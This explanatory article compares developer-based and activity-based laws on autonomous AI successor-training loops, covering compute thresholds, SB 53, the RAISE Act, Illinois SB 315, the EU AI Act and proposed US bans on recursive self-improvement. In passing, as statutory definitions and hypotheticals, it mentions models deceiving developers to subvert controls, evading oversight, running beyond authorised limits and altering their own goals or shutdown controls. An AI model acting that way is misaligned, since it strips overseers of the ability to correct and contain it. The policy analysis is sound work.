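# Activity-based and developer-based rules on autonomous AI training

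## What is the choice between regulating developers and regulating the activity?

A legislature can limit the use of AI systems to train other AI systems in two main ways. A developer-based rule puts duties on people or companies that meet a definition of "developer", usually because they have used a great deal of computing to train a model, earn a great deal of revenue, or both. An activity-based rule forbids or requires a license for a particular act, in this case running a process in which AI trains AI, regardless of who does it or which model they use. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots) place their heaviest duties on the makers of the largest models.

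The choice may make little difference for a company that owns a giant data centre and lets its own model train the next one, because the company is both a large developer and the one carrying out the activity. It matters more for people who have never trained a large model. They can now download a model that somebody else trained, often in another country, and set it to improve itself. A rule on the activity would cover them, but a rule on large developers might not.

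### Weights, fine-tuning and training compute

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training sets these numbers. A program feeds the model text split into tokens (words or parts of words), measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights are saved as a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further.

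Some companies keep that file private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish it, which makes the model open-weight. Further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning, and it usually takes a small fraction of the original effort because the model already has its general abilities. A person who fine-tunes or otherwise alters a model that someone else trained is called a downstream modifier.

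Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training a model. A compute threshold is an amount of it above which a law applies. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. Passing one token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so 2N operations. Working backwards, to find how much each weight contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, so 4N. That makes 6N for each token, and there are D tokens. The word "active" is there because many recent models send each token through only some of their weights, and N counts only those.

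Suppose a developer trained a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 150,000 times less. Even five hundred such runs, one after another, would add up to only 1/300 of the original training compute. But the formula omits the compute used to test the result or to run an AI agent that decides what to try next. Those extras may be small in ordinary fine-tuning, but they could exceed the training compute when an agent reads, writes and tests for days between short training runs.

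### One turn of the loop

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It cites a small study that sorted AI researchers' work into six tasks: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Companies already give parts of this work to AI. One workshop participant from a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. A human still decided what the environments were for and what to do with them.

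In an autonomous successor-training loop, an AI system plans, runs and judges the training of a further model, and the result is used in the next round, without a human deciding each round. The AI system is an agent, meaning a model with access to tools, so it can write code, run it, read the output and continue for hours without a new instruction.

A turn begins with a current model and its score on a set of tests. The agent proposes a change, such as a different mix of training data or a different learning rate (which scales how much each weight changes at each training step). It writes the code for the change, launches a training run and restarts the run if it crashes. When the run ends, the agent tests the new model. If the score has gone up, it keeps the new model. Otherwise, it discards the new model, notes what failed and goes back to the old one. The next turn starts from whichever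 model the agent kept.

This process can take a looser or a tighter form. In the looser form, the same agent runs every turn and only the model under training changes. In the tighter form, the kept model becomes the agent, so if it has become better at AI research, the next turn has a better researcher. The tighter form is closer to what most people mean by recursive self-improvement (RSI), the phrase that most bills and campaigns use. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) explains RSI as an AI system creating a better one, which creates an even better one, and so on, and traces the idea back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965.

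Conitzer also tried a small version of the first step. As an ordinary user with no special access, Conitzer asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system trained a small model from one general prompt, without further help. When Conitzer asked it to improve that model, it tried and evaluated several changes, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that trained it, as one would expect with so little computing power. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the separate steps no longer need an expert to carry them out, but hardly any evidence that a loop on that scale would produce a dangerous model. The process was also not a closed loop, since a person typed the second prompt. It is hard to draft a rule that settles how much human involvement takes a process outside the definition. Conitzer's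 own working group ran into this problem at a safety event in October 2026, when its members found that they had to be clearer about what they meant by RSI.

### The parts of a rule

Lawyers can break most rules of this kind into the same parts. For example, an invented rule might read: "A company that has trained a model with more than X operations must publish a safety plan before releasing it, unless the model is solely for military use. A company that knowingly fails to do so is liable to a fine." This rule binds companies. Its trigger is having trained a model with more than X operations, its requirement is to publish a safety plan before release, its exemption is for solely military models, and its penalty is a fine.

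The word "knowingly" is the mental element, which is what a person must have known, intended or recklessly ignored to be liable. Recklessness usually means being aware of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Some rules have no mental element, so breaching the rule is enough to make a person liable. The mental element matters more than usual with AI agents, because a person can give an agent a broad task ("make this program score better") without expecting it to train a new model.

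The trigger is the part that distinguishes the approaches. Besides developer-based and activity-based rules, there are capability-based rules, which depend on what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way, and origin-based rules, which depend on the country or company a model comes from. The wordings below are again invented.

| Kind of rule | Specimen wording | Fact that sets it off |
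|---|---|---|
| Developer-based | "Any person who has trained a model with more than X operations must publish a safety plan." | The person's record as a developer |
| Activity-based | "Any person who runs an autonomous successor-training loop without a licence commits an offence." | What the person did |
| Capability-based | "Any person who holds a model able to train its own successor unaided must report it." | What the model can do |
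| Origin-based | "Any person who uses a model made in a listed country must register it." | Where the model came from |

All four specimens bind "any person", but only one of them is activity-based. A rule's reach depends on the description that follows those opening words. A bill that begins "no person shall" reaches only a handful of companies if the next line limits the duty to models that the same person trained and that exceed a compute threshold, even though its sponsor may describe it as applying to everyone. A rule that names only "developers" can also be very broad if its definition of a developer includes anyone who changes a model's weights.

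A statute can also combine the four triggers. A legislature could forbid the loop only when the model in it passes a capability test, or only when the person running it has more than a certain amount of computing power. Each added condition narrows the rule and requires someone to establish another fact before the rule applies.

### Why the question became live in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,324 signatories by the start of August, according to Willison (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research,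 and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. They did not specify whom a slowdown would bind or what it would stop. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls the term "pacing" vague and suggests making it concrete by specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and giving companies incentives to move people and computing power elsewhere once a threshold is passed. That proposal starts from activities, although the resources it would redirect belong to the leading companies.

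The most detailed measurement so far came in November, when METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how well the evidence applies to messier work, because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning,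 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even so, a doubling would be a large effect. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so to double the total rate, methods alone must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.

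The letter and the assessment are about companies with enormous amounts of computing power. They leave open what a person with a downloaded model and a modest cluster of chips could achieve, and much of the choice between the two approaches depends on that. If the danger of an autonomous loop comes mainly from the scale at which it runs, a rule for large developers covers most of it and places little burden on anyone else, but if a good enough method can make up for scale, the rule misses people who could pose a danger. According to Conitzer, an ordinary user's small allotment of compute keeps the results weak, but a few key improvements in the algorithms might be enough for an AI system to train a model more powerful than itself.

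### A researcher and a downloaded model

The rules can be compared by applying them to one example. A researcher at a university in the country whose law is in question downloads an open-weight model from a public website. A Chinese company trained the model and published its weights. The model is the same size as the one in the calculation above, so training it took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The researcher has never trained a large model from scratch, earns nothing from the work, has no contact with the Chinese company and uses the university's own computing cluster. The example has four versions, which differ in what happens next.

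- Version A: The researcher fine-tunes the model by hand, choosing the data and the settings, launching each run, and reading the results before deciding whether to do another.
- Version B: The researcher approves one training run, including its data and its purpose, and lets an AI agent tune the settings. The agent tries a number of learning rates and run lengths and reports the best combination. The work stops there until the researcher decides what to do with the result.
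- Version C: The researcher sets up the downloaded model as an agent, gives it the goal of raising its own score on a set of AI research tasks, starts a closed loop and leaves it running. The model proposes changes, trains new versions of itself and tests them, and each version that it keeps runs the next turn. Nobody reviews the turns as they happen.
- Version D: The researcher does everything in version C and then publishes the resulting weights on a public website, where anyone can download them and start a new loop from that point.

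## Whom do the compute-threshold laws bind?

Four laws use a compute threshold to determine which AI developers have special duties: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, SB 315 in Illinois and the EU's AI Act. In practice they bind a small number of large companies. None of them forbids an autonomous successor-training loop, even for those companies. They require a company to assess, manage and report certain risks from its models, and they cover a loop only as one possible source of those risks.

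The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have been in force since August 2025, and SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that rewrote it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, although many of the Illinois duties begin a year later.

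| Law | Training compute | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | What makes someone a developer | Research exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Having trained a frontier model, or initiated its training | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Having trained a frontier model, or initiated its training | Academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state |
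| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Training a frontier model, or initiating its training | None |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (a presumption) | None | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Models solely for scientific research, and research before a model reaches the market |

### Who counts as a developer

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model, or initiated its training, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a group cannot avoid the revenue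 test by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no income.

SB 53's treatment of people who build on someone else's model depends on the words "the person has used." Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes the weights, and a second company fine-tunes it with 10²¹. SB 53 counts both the original training and any later changes toward a model's total, so the fine-tuned version is also a frontier model. But the second company has used only 10²¹ operations, so on the natural reading it isn't a frontier developer. A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the amount has to meet the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those include the original training run. But that argument would make the words "the person has used" nearly redundant, and courts usually avoid such readings.

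The same clause leaves a gap, because a frontier model can exist without a frontier developer. If one developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model. But neither developer has used 10²⁶ operations, so neither is a frontier developer.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions nearly word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps the threshold and the revenue test but drops the reference to what the person has used. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without specifying whose computing power. The company that fine-tuned with 10²¹ operations would therefore have a somewhat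 weaker defence in Illinois, though "using" still refers most naturally to the computing in its own training run.

The word "initiated" could matter for automated research, because an AI agent might launch a training run that no employee ordered. New York and Illinois define a person as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so the agent cannot be the developer, and the obvious candidate is the company that started the agent. The same definition excludes government laboratories from both laws.

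The EU regulates whoever places a model on the market, rather than whoever trains it. Article 3 of the AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. Providers owe extra duties if the model has "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the Act presumes systemic risk when cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can also designate models on other criteria. Providers may contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines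 also contain a separate test for downstream modifiers.

The laws differ in which computing they count toward the threshold. The state laws count the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) and other material modifications. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that the EU total also includes the computing used to produce synthetic training data. The state laws do not mention this computing, which could be a large part of the total when one model writes the training material for the next.

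New York's university exemption has little effect at present. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) puts the cost of training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at more than $100 million. Few universities could spend that much on one model, so a university in California or Illinois hardly needs an exemption, at least until computing becomes far cheaper.

### What a company must do about its own training loop

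California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten matters, two of which concern work inside the company. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A company that lets its best model run training experiments is using that model internally, and probably extensively, so its framework should cover that use. But SB 53 does not prescribe particular controls. A framework that allowed a closed loop under automated monitoring could satisfy the statute as well as one that required a human to approve every round.

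A large frontier developer must comply with the framework it has published, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the company committed in its framework to human approval of each round and then removed the human, the Attorney General could sue. The company could instead rewrite the framework before removing the human, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

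The definition of catastrophic risk narrows these duties. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Rapid self-improvement is not on the list, so a company has to consider it only if it could lead to one of those outcomes. A company that judged its self-improvement loop well contained might conclude in good faith that the loop could not lead to any of them.

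Much of the remaining disclosure depends on release. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. A model used only inside the company to train its successors needs no such report. For internal use, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. New York and Illinois give the receiving agency a say in the schedule. SB 53's framework duty requires the company to have a process for assessing internal use, which counts against reading "any assessment" as covering only the assessments a company happens to make. However, SB 53 does not specify how often the company must run that process or how thorough it must be.

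When a loop goes wrong, the laws may not require an incident report until someone has been harmed. All three states define a critical safety incident as one of four events: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the deception can happen before anyone is harmed. If engineers found that a loop had run for a week beyond its authorised limits and shut it down, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had deceived them in this way. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have grounds to believe one has occurred.

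Illinois adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, checks whether the company has substantially complied with the statute's framework and transparency requirements, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor would therefore check whether a company keeps its promises about automated research, but the Act does not empower the auditor to stop the research. New York and Illinois come closer than California to requiring a licence, because no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give names, addresses, owners and contact people, but it need not describe how the company trains its models.

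Another gap appears when automated research succeeds. The framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summaries all concern a company's *frontier models*. Suppose such a model discovers a much more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a successor from scratch with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. The company remains a frontier developer in California because it "has trained" a frontier model, and it still has to manage the risks of using the original model as a researcher. But the successor is not a frontier model, even though it may be more capable. If it takes over the research in the next round, the duties on internal use no longer clearly apply.

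In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. Whether these duties apply to a model that never leaves the company is open to dispute. A company that has placed nothing on the market does not look like a provider. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a company's own model when it serves "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Article 52 gives some support to this broader reading, because it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the threshold, which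 can be well before release. Still, a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack, so the stronger reading seems to be that the duties do not apply to a model the company never intends to release.

The American state laws impose duties on more developers than they penalize. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large frontier developers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation in all three states and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. The Illinois amounts appear in the General Assembly's enrolled text of SB 315. A start-up that raised enough money for a 10²⁶ run before earning much would have these duties but would not face the usual penalties. Two federal proposals of 2026, the draft Great American AI Act and the AI Kill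 Switch Act, are also developer-based. A federal statute could displace the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Why legislators chose training compute

California's legislature wrote in the statute that it wanted to follow the most advanced research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Training compute suits that aim. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that more compute generally brings greater capability, and that developers can estimate the amount before a training run and regulators can verify it afterwards. A company therefore knows in advance that it will take on new duties and has time to prepare. Training runs above the threshold are also so expensive that any company doing one can afford lawyers and a safety team.

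An ordinary researcher's work falls far below the compute threshold. Using 10²⁶ operations would take more than five million fine-tuning runs like the one in the earlier calculation.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the months after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, defends compute thresholds from the point of view of start-ups. It argues that if regulators dropped compute and looked directly for dangerous capabilities, they would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could easily afford. A compute threshold can instead decide which models need testing, and the test results can then decide whether to impose restrictions. Other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release. This is a good argument for having some cheap filter, but it is weaker support for the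 current state laws, which use the threshold to decide who must write a framework and have no second stage in which a bad test result automatically leads to restrictions.

### Does training compute still track the danger?

Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops catching the models it was written to cover. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take a sixteenth as many after three years, about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. In a little under four years, the 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the Chinese model in the running example would be enough. The estimates come from past research, and the pace may not hold. Automated AI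 research is one reason to expect it to quicken.

Defenders answer that new dangers are likely to appear first in the largest models, so regulators can catch them there and adjust the threshold afterwards. This argument holds for the first appearance of a capability, which is all that the Transformer article claims. The article deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should later rise as frontier models grow or fall as smaller models become dangerous. Whether they fall matters more for a person with a downloaded model.

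The laws also differ in how easily their thresholds can be changed. The European Commission can amend its threshold and can classify a model below it as having systemic risk, so 10²⁵ operations is sufficient but not necessary for coverage, as Bullock and colleagues observe. In the three states, exceeding 10²⁶ is necessary. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, but only the legislature can change the number. An early version of SB 1047 partly avoided this problem by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed that test and added a $100 million cost floor. These changes made the bill less likely to cover harmless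 models but more likely to miss capable models that cost less to train.

A further objection is that compute thresholds may miss small models made with the help of large ones. A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation, and obtain much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the EU guidelines include the larger model's compute in the test for whether a distilled version counts as a general-purpose model at all. The state laws add earlier training only when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model". A small model trained from scratch on a large model's outputs is arguably not a modification of it, so its compute count would start from zero.

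Training-compute thresholds also leave out the computing a model does after training, just as they leave out an agent's work between training runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold.

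Transformer suggests counting reinforcement learning or thinking time as well, or restoring a test of similar capability, and admits that this would be "a bit of a fudge". Counting thinking time would also remove one of the threshold's main advantages, which is that a developer can estimate the size of a training run beforehand. The developer can't estimate how long its customers, or its own agents, will later leave the model running.

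### A trigger based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that legislators should keep binding only a small group of companies, but identify them by their spending rather than by the computing that went into a model. Their example covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This rule is still developer-based, but unlike the state laws, it can cover a company that has no model above a compute threshold.

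The first of their two main reasons is that training compute is becoming hard to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count failed runs, synthetic data, and learning that continues after release. Automated research makes the counting harder. If a model above the threshold does much of the work of finding a new design, and the company uses that design to train a model below the threshold, legislators would have to decide whether the new model, and any models it helps to design, should inherit the first model's status. Any answer requires someone to judge how much of the discovery was due to the AI rather than to people. A spending test avoids this question because the company has the same duties whichever model did the work.

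The other reason is that many risks come from the organisation itself. A company can fail to guard an algorithm that would let a rival build a dangerous model, hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or use a misaligned model to create and monitor other models. A company-based statute could require companies to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether through a new model, a new kind of training or a new algorithm. A decision to close the training loop would fit that description well. SB 53 already takes this approach in part, using a compute threshold to identify the companies it covers and then regulating some of their internal practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixed design like this a sensible intermediate step.

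Companies might try to evade the spending test by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with such schemes in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so evasion would be easy to notice. That seems right for companies of this size. But the test has another drawback, which is that it would cover a company that spends heavily on cautious work and miss a frugal one that finds a much cheaper method.

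They take more seriously the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that duties on the largest companies would then still be necessary but might no longer be enough, and they admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on using or possessing powerful models might become necessary, but these would put personal liberty at serious risk and might not work unless other countries cooperated. California's legislature left the same problem open when it found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

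## What would a rule against the activity itself say?

In the autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several ways to stop AI systems from building better AI systems. Some of these proposals would bind anyone, however little computing power or money they have, but a rule can do that without being activity-based. The most detailed proposal, a Senate bill, depends on what a system can do, so a person could break it without starting a training run. A planned House bill depends more on what a system does, but its reported criminal penalties are for other acts.

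### A ban on having a capable system

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with any of several traits that could lead to it, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on milder rules. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, though a member of the next Congress could reintroduce it.

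The ban on superintelligence is capability-based. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from before the bill's introduction, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The word "match" makes the first definition much wider, because a prosecutor could argue that some current systems already match people across a broad range of tasks. Press accounts of the bill itself mention only systems that exceed human ability. The phrase about easy modification matters for open-weight models, which anyone with the right skills and hardware can modify.

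The bill comes closest to banning AI research by AI in a rule that would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that examined the text in November, the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, the first of which is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

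Two invented cases show why this is not a rule against the loop. In the first, a small firm downloads a model that can carry out AI research unaided and uses it only to answer customers' emails. The firm has never trained anything, but it possesses a system with the forbidden capacity. In the second, a hobbyist runs an autonomous successor-training loop with a model too weak to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The first characteristic doesn't apply to that model, so the hobbyist would break that part of the rule only if the loop produced a model that could do either.

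The four verbs also make the bill broad. "Deploy" covers both internal and external use, so a company could not avoid the ban by keeping its best model for its own researchers. That would close a gap in California's SB 53, which requires a transparency report only when a model becomes available to a third party. "Fund" could cover an investor or a foundation that never handles the model. "Possess" matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the file possesses the model before running it.

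### How would anyone know that a model has the capacity?

The bill's scope depends heavily on the word "capacity", because current models do some AI research tasks much better than others. On a narrow reading, a system has the capacity to automate "the process" only if it can do all of it. On a broad reading, automating one substantial part is enough, and any good coding model might qualify. Courts usually resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, which would support the narrow reading, but few researchers would want to rely on that when they could go to prison.

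"Greatly accelerate" raises a different problem, because acceleration depends on the setting as well as the model. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic described a company with enormous computing power for its experiments. The same model might hardly speed up the work of a student with one graphics card, who spends most of the day waiting for training runs to finish. The bill would need to specify the setting in which research with the model is compared to research without it. If that setting is a leading laboratory, the student's copy is forbidden even though it does little to speed up the student's work. If it is wherever the model is being used, the same model could be legal for the student but illegal for the laboratory.

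A regulator could settle much of this with a standard test. For example, it could give each model the same research problems, computing budget and tools, and list the models that pass. That would also help people who download a model and cannot afford to test it themselves. However, a model's score depends on the software around it as well as on its weights. If someone published a better agent program a month after the test, everyone holding a previously legal model might then possess an illegal system without having changed its weights.

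### What a person would have to know, and the punishment

Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The sponsors' summary gives a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals, which it compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti reports that this maximum applies "in some cases", so not every breach would carry it. The summary says companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. These penalties also apply to attempts to violate or get round the bans.

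A recklessness standard would probably protect a person who had no idea what a model could do, but it would give much less protection to someone who had read about the model's research abilities and kept the file anyway. If the developer had published a test showing that the model could do most of an AI researcher's job, a prosecutor could use that result as evidence that a user knew the risk. Honest testing by the original developer would therefore increase the legal danger for everyone who later downloaded the model, and some developers might respond by testing or publishing less. A legislature could avoid this problem by making the tests compulsory, or by limiting the criminal offence to models that a regulator had already listed.

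Unlike the two bans, the pause would lead to a form of licensing. It would stop the development of advanced systems until the new department had written its rules. Firms would then have to submit plans before developing such a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which might allow someone to keep a model after making it safer. Removal seems more practical for some abilities than for others. A developer might train a model to refuse to help with weapons, but the ability to do AI research draws on programming, statistics and the analysis of experiments, which are among the main reasons people use these models.

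### Changing the verb

The precursor rule could become activity-based with a fairly small change. It could forbid anyone to use a system to automate AI research without a licence, rather than forbid anyone to possess a system capable of automating it. The firm that answers emails would then comply, but the hobbyist with the weak model might not. A prosecutor would need to show what happened on a particular computer rather than what a model could do in a test. Defining the forbidden use would be harder than replacing "possess" with "use", because ordinary research already involves a good deal of automation.

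The sponsors might reasonably object that a rule on use takes effect too late. If a loop can make large gains in a few days, the authorities may have little time to act once it has started, whereas a ban on possession lets them act before it starts. Legislatures ban the possession of some weapons and dangerous materials for this reason. The argument is strong for things that have few harmless uses and are hard to copy, but weaker for a general-purpose model, which may have millions of harmless users and which anyone can copy. The case for a possession rule depends on how quickly a loop could become dangerous and whether the authorities could remove the model from circulation.

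### A conditional ban on self-improvement

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closer to a rule against the activity itself. Khanna had not yet introduced the bill in late September 2026, when he shared a summary, but not the text, with the news channel CNBC. According to Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would ban recursive self-improvement by AI models. It would also ban models from changing, "on their own", their main goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down. Both bans would last until the federal government had safeguards in place and a new agency approved the activity.

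Under this description, a model that could improve itself but never did would be legal. The model's conduct would trigger the rule, but a court cannot punish a model, so the drafter would have to specify who is responsible when a model begins to improve itself. That could be the person who started the agent, the company that owns the computers, or the developer who trained the model. The phrase "on their own" also seems to apply to changes in the model's objectives and controls. It is less clear whether a process would still count as recursive self-improvement if a person approved each round.

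The bill's reported criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. An engineer who ran a forbidden loop with every safeguard switched on, and never deployed the result, does not obviously fit either description. The agency might still fine the company or refuse it a licence, but the most serious sanctions seem to target running the loop only indirectly.

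Much of the rest of the plan is about a few large companies. The new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. The bill's ban could apply to anyone, including a person working alone with a downloaded model, but its inspection system is built for large companies and would rarely reach such a person.

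A "knowingly" standard suits this kind of rule better than a recklessness standard. A person who deploys a system without approval can usually find out whether approval exists, just as a driver can check whether a licence has expired. Under the Senate bill's precursor rule, a person would instead have to make a technical judgment about what a model might be able to do.

### A shorter bill, and a British one

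Casar has since suggested a narrower approach. In early November 2026, a day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. In a *Machine Gods* podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against RSI in the new Congress and thought it might attract some Republican support. The proposed restriction seems to be temporary, lasting until people have better control of the situation.

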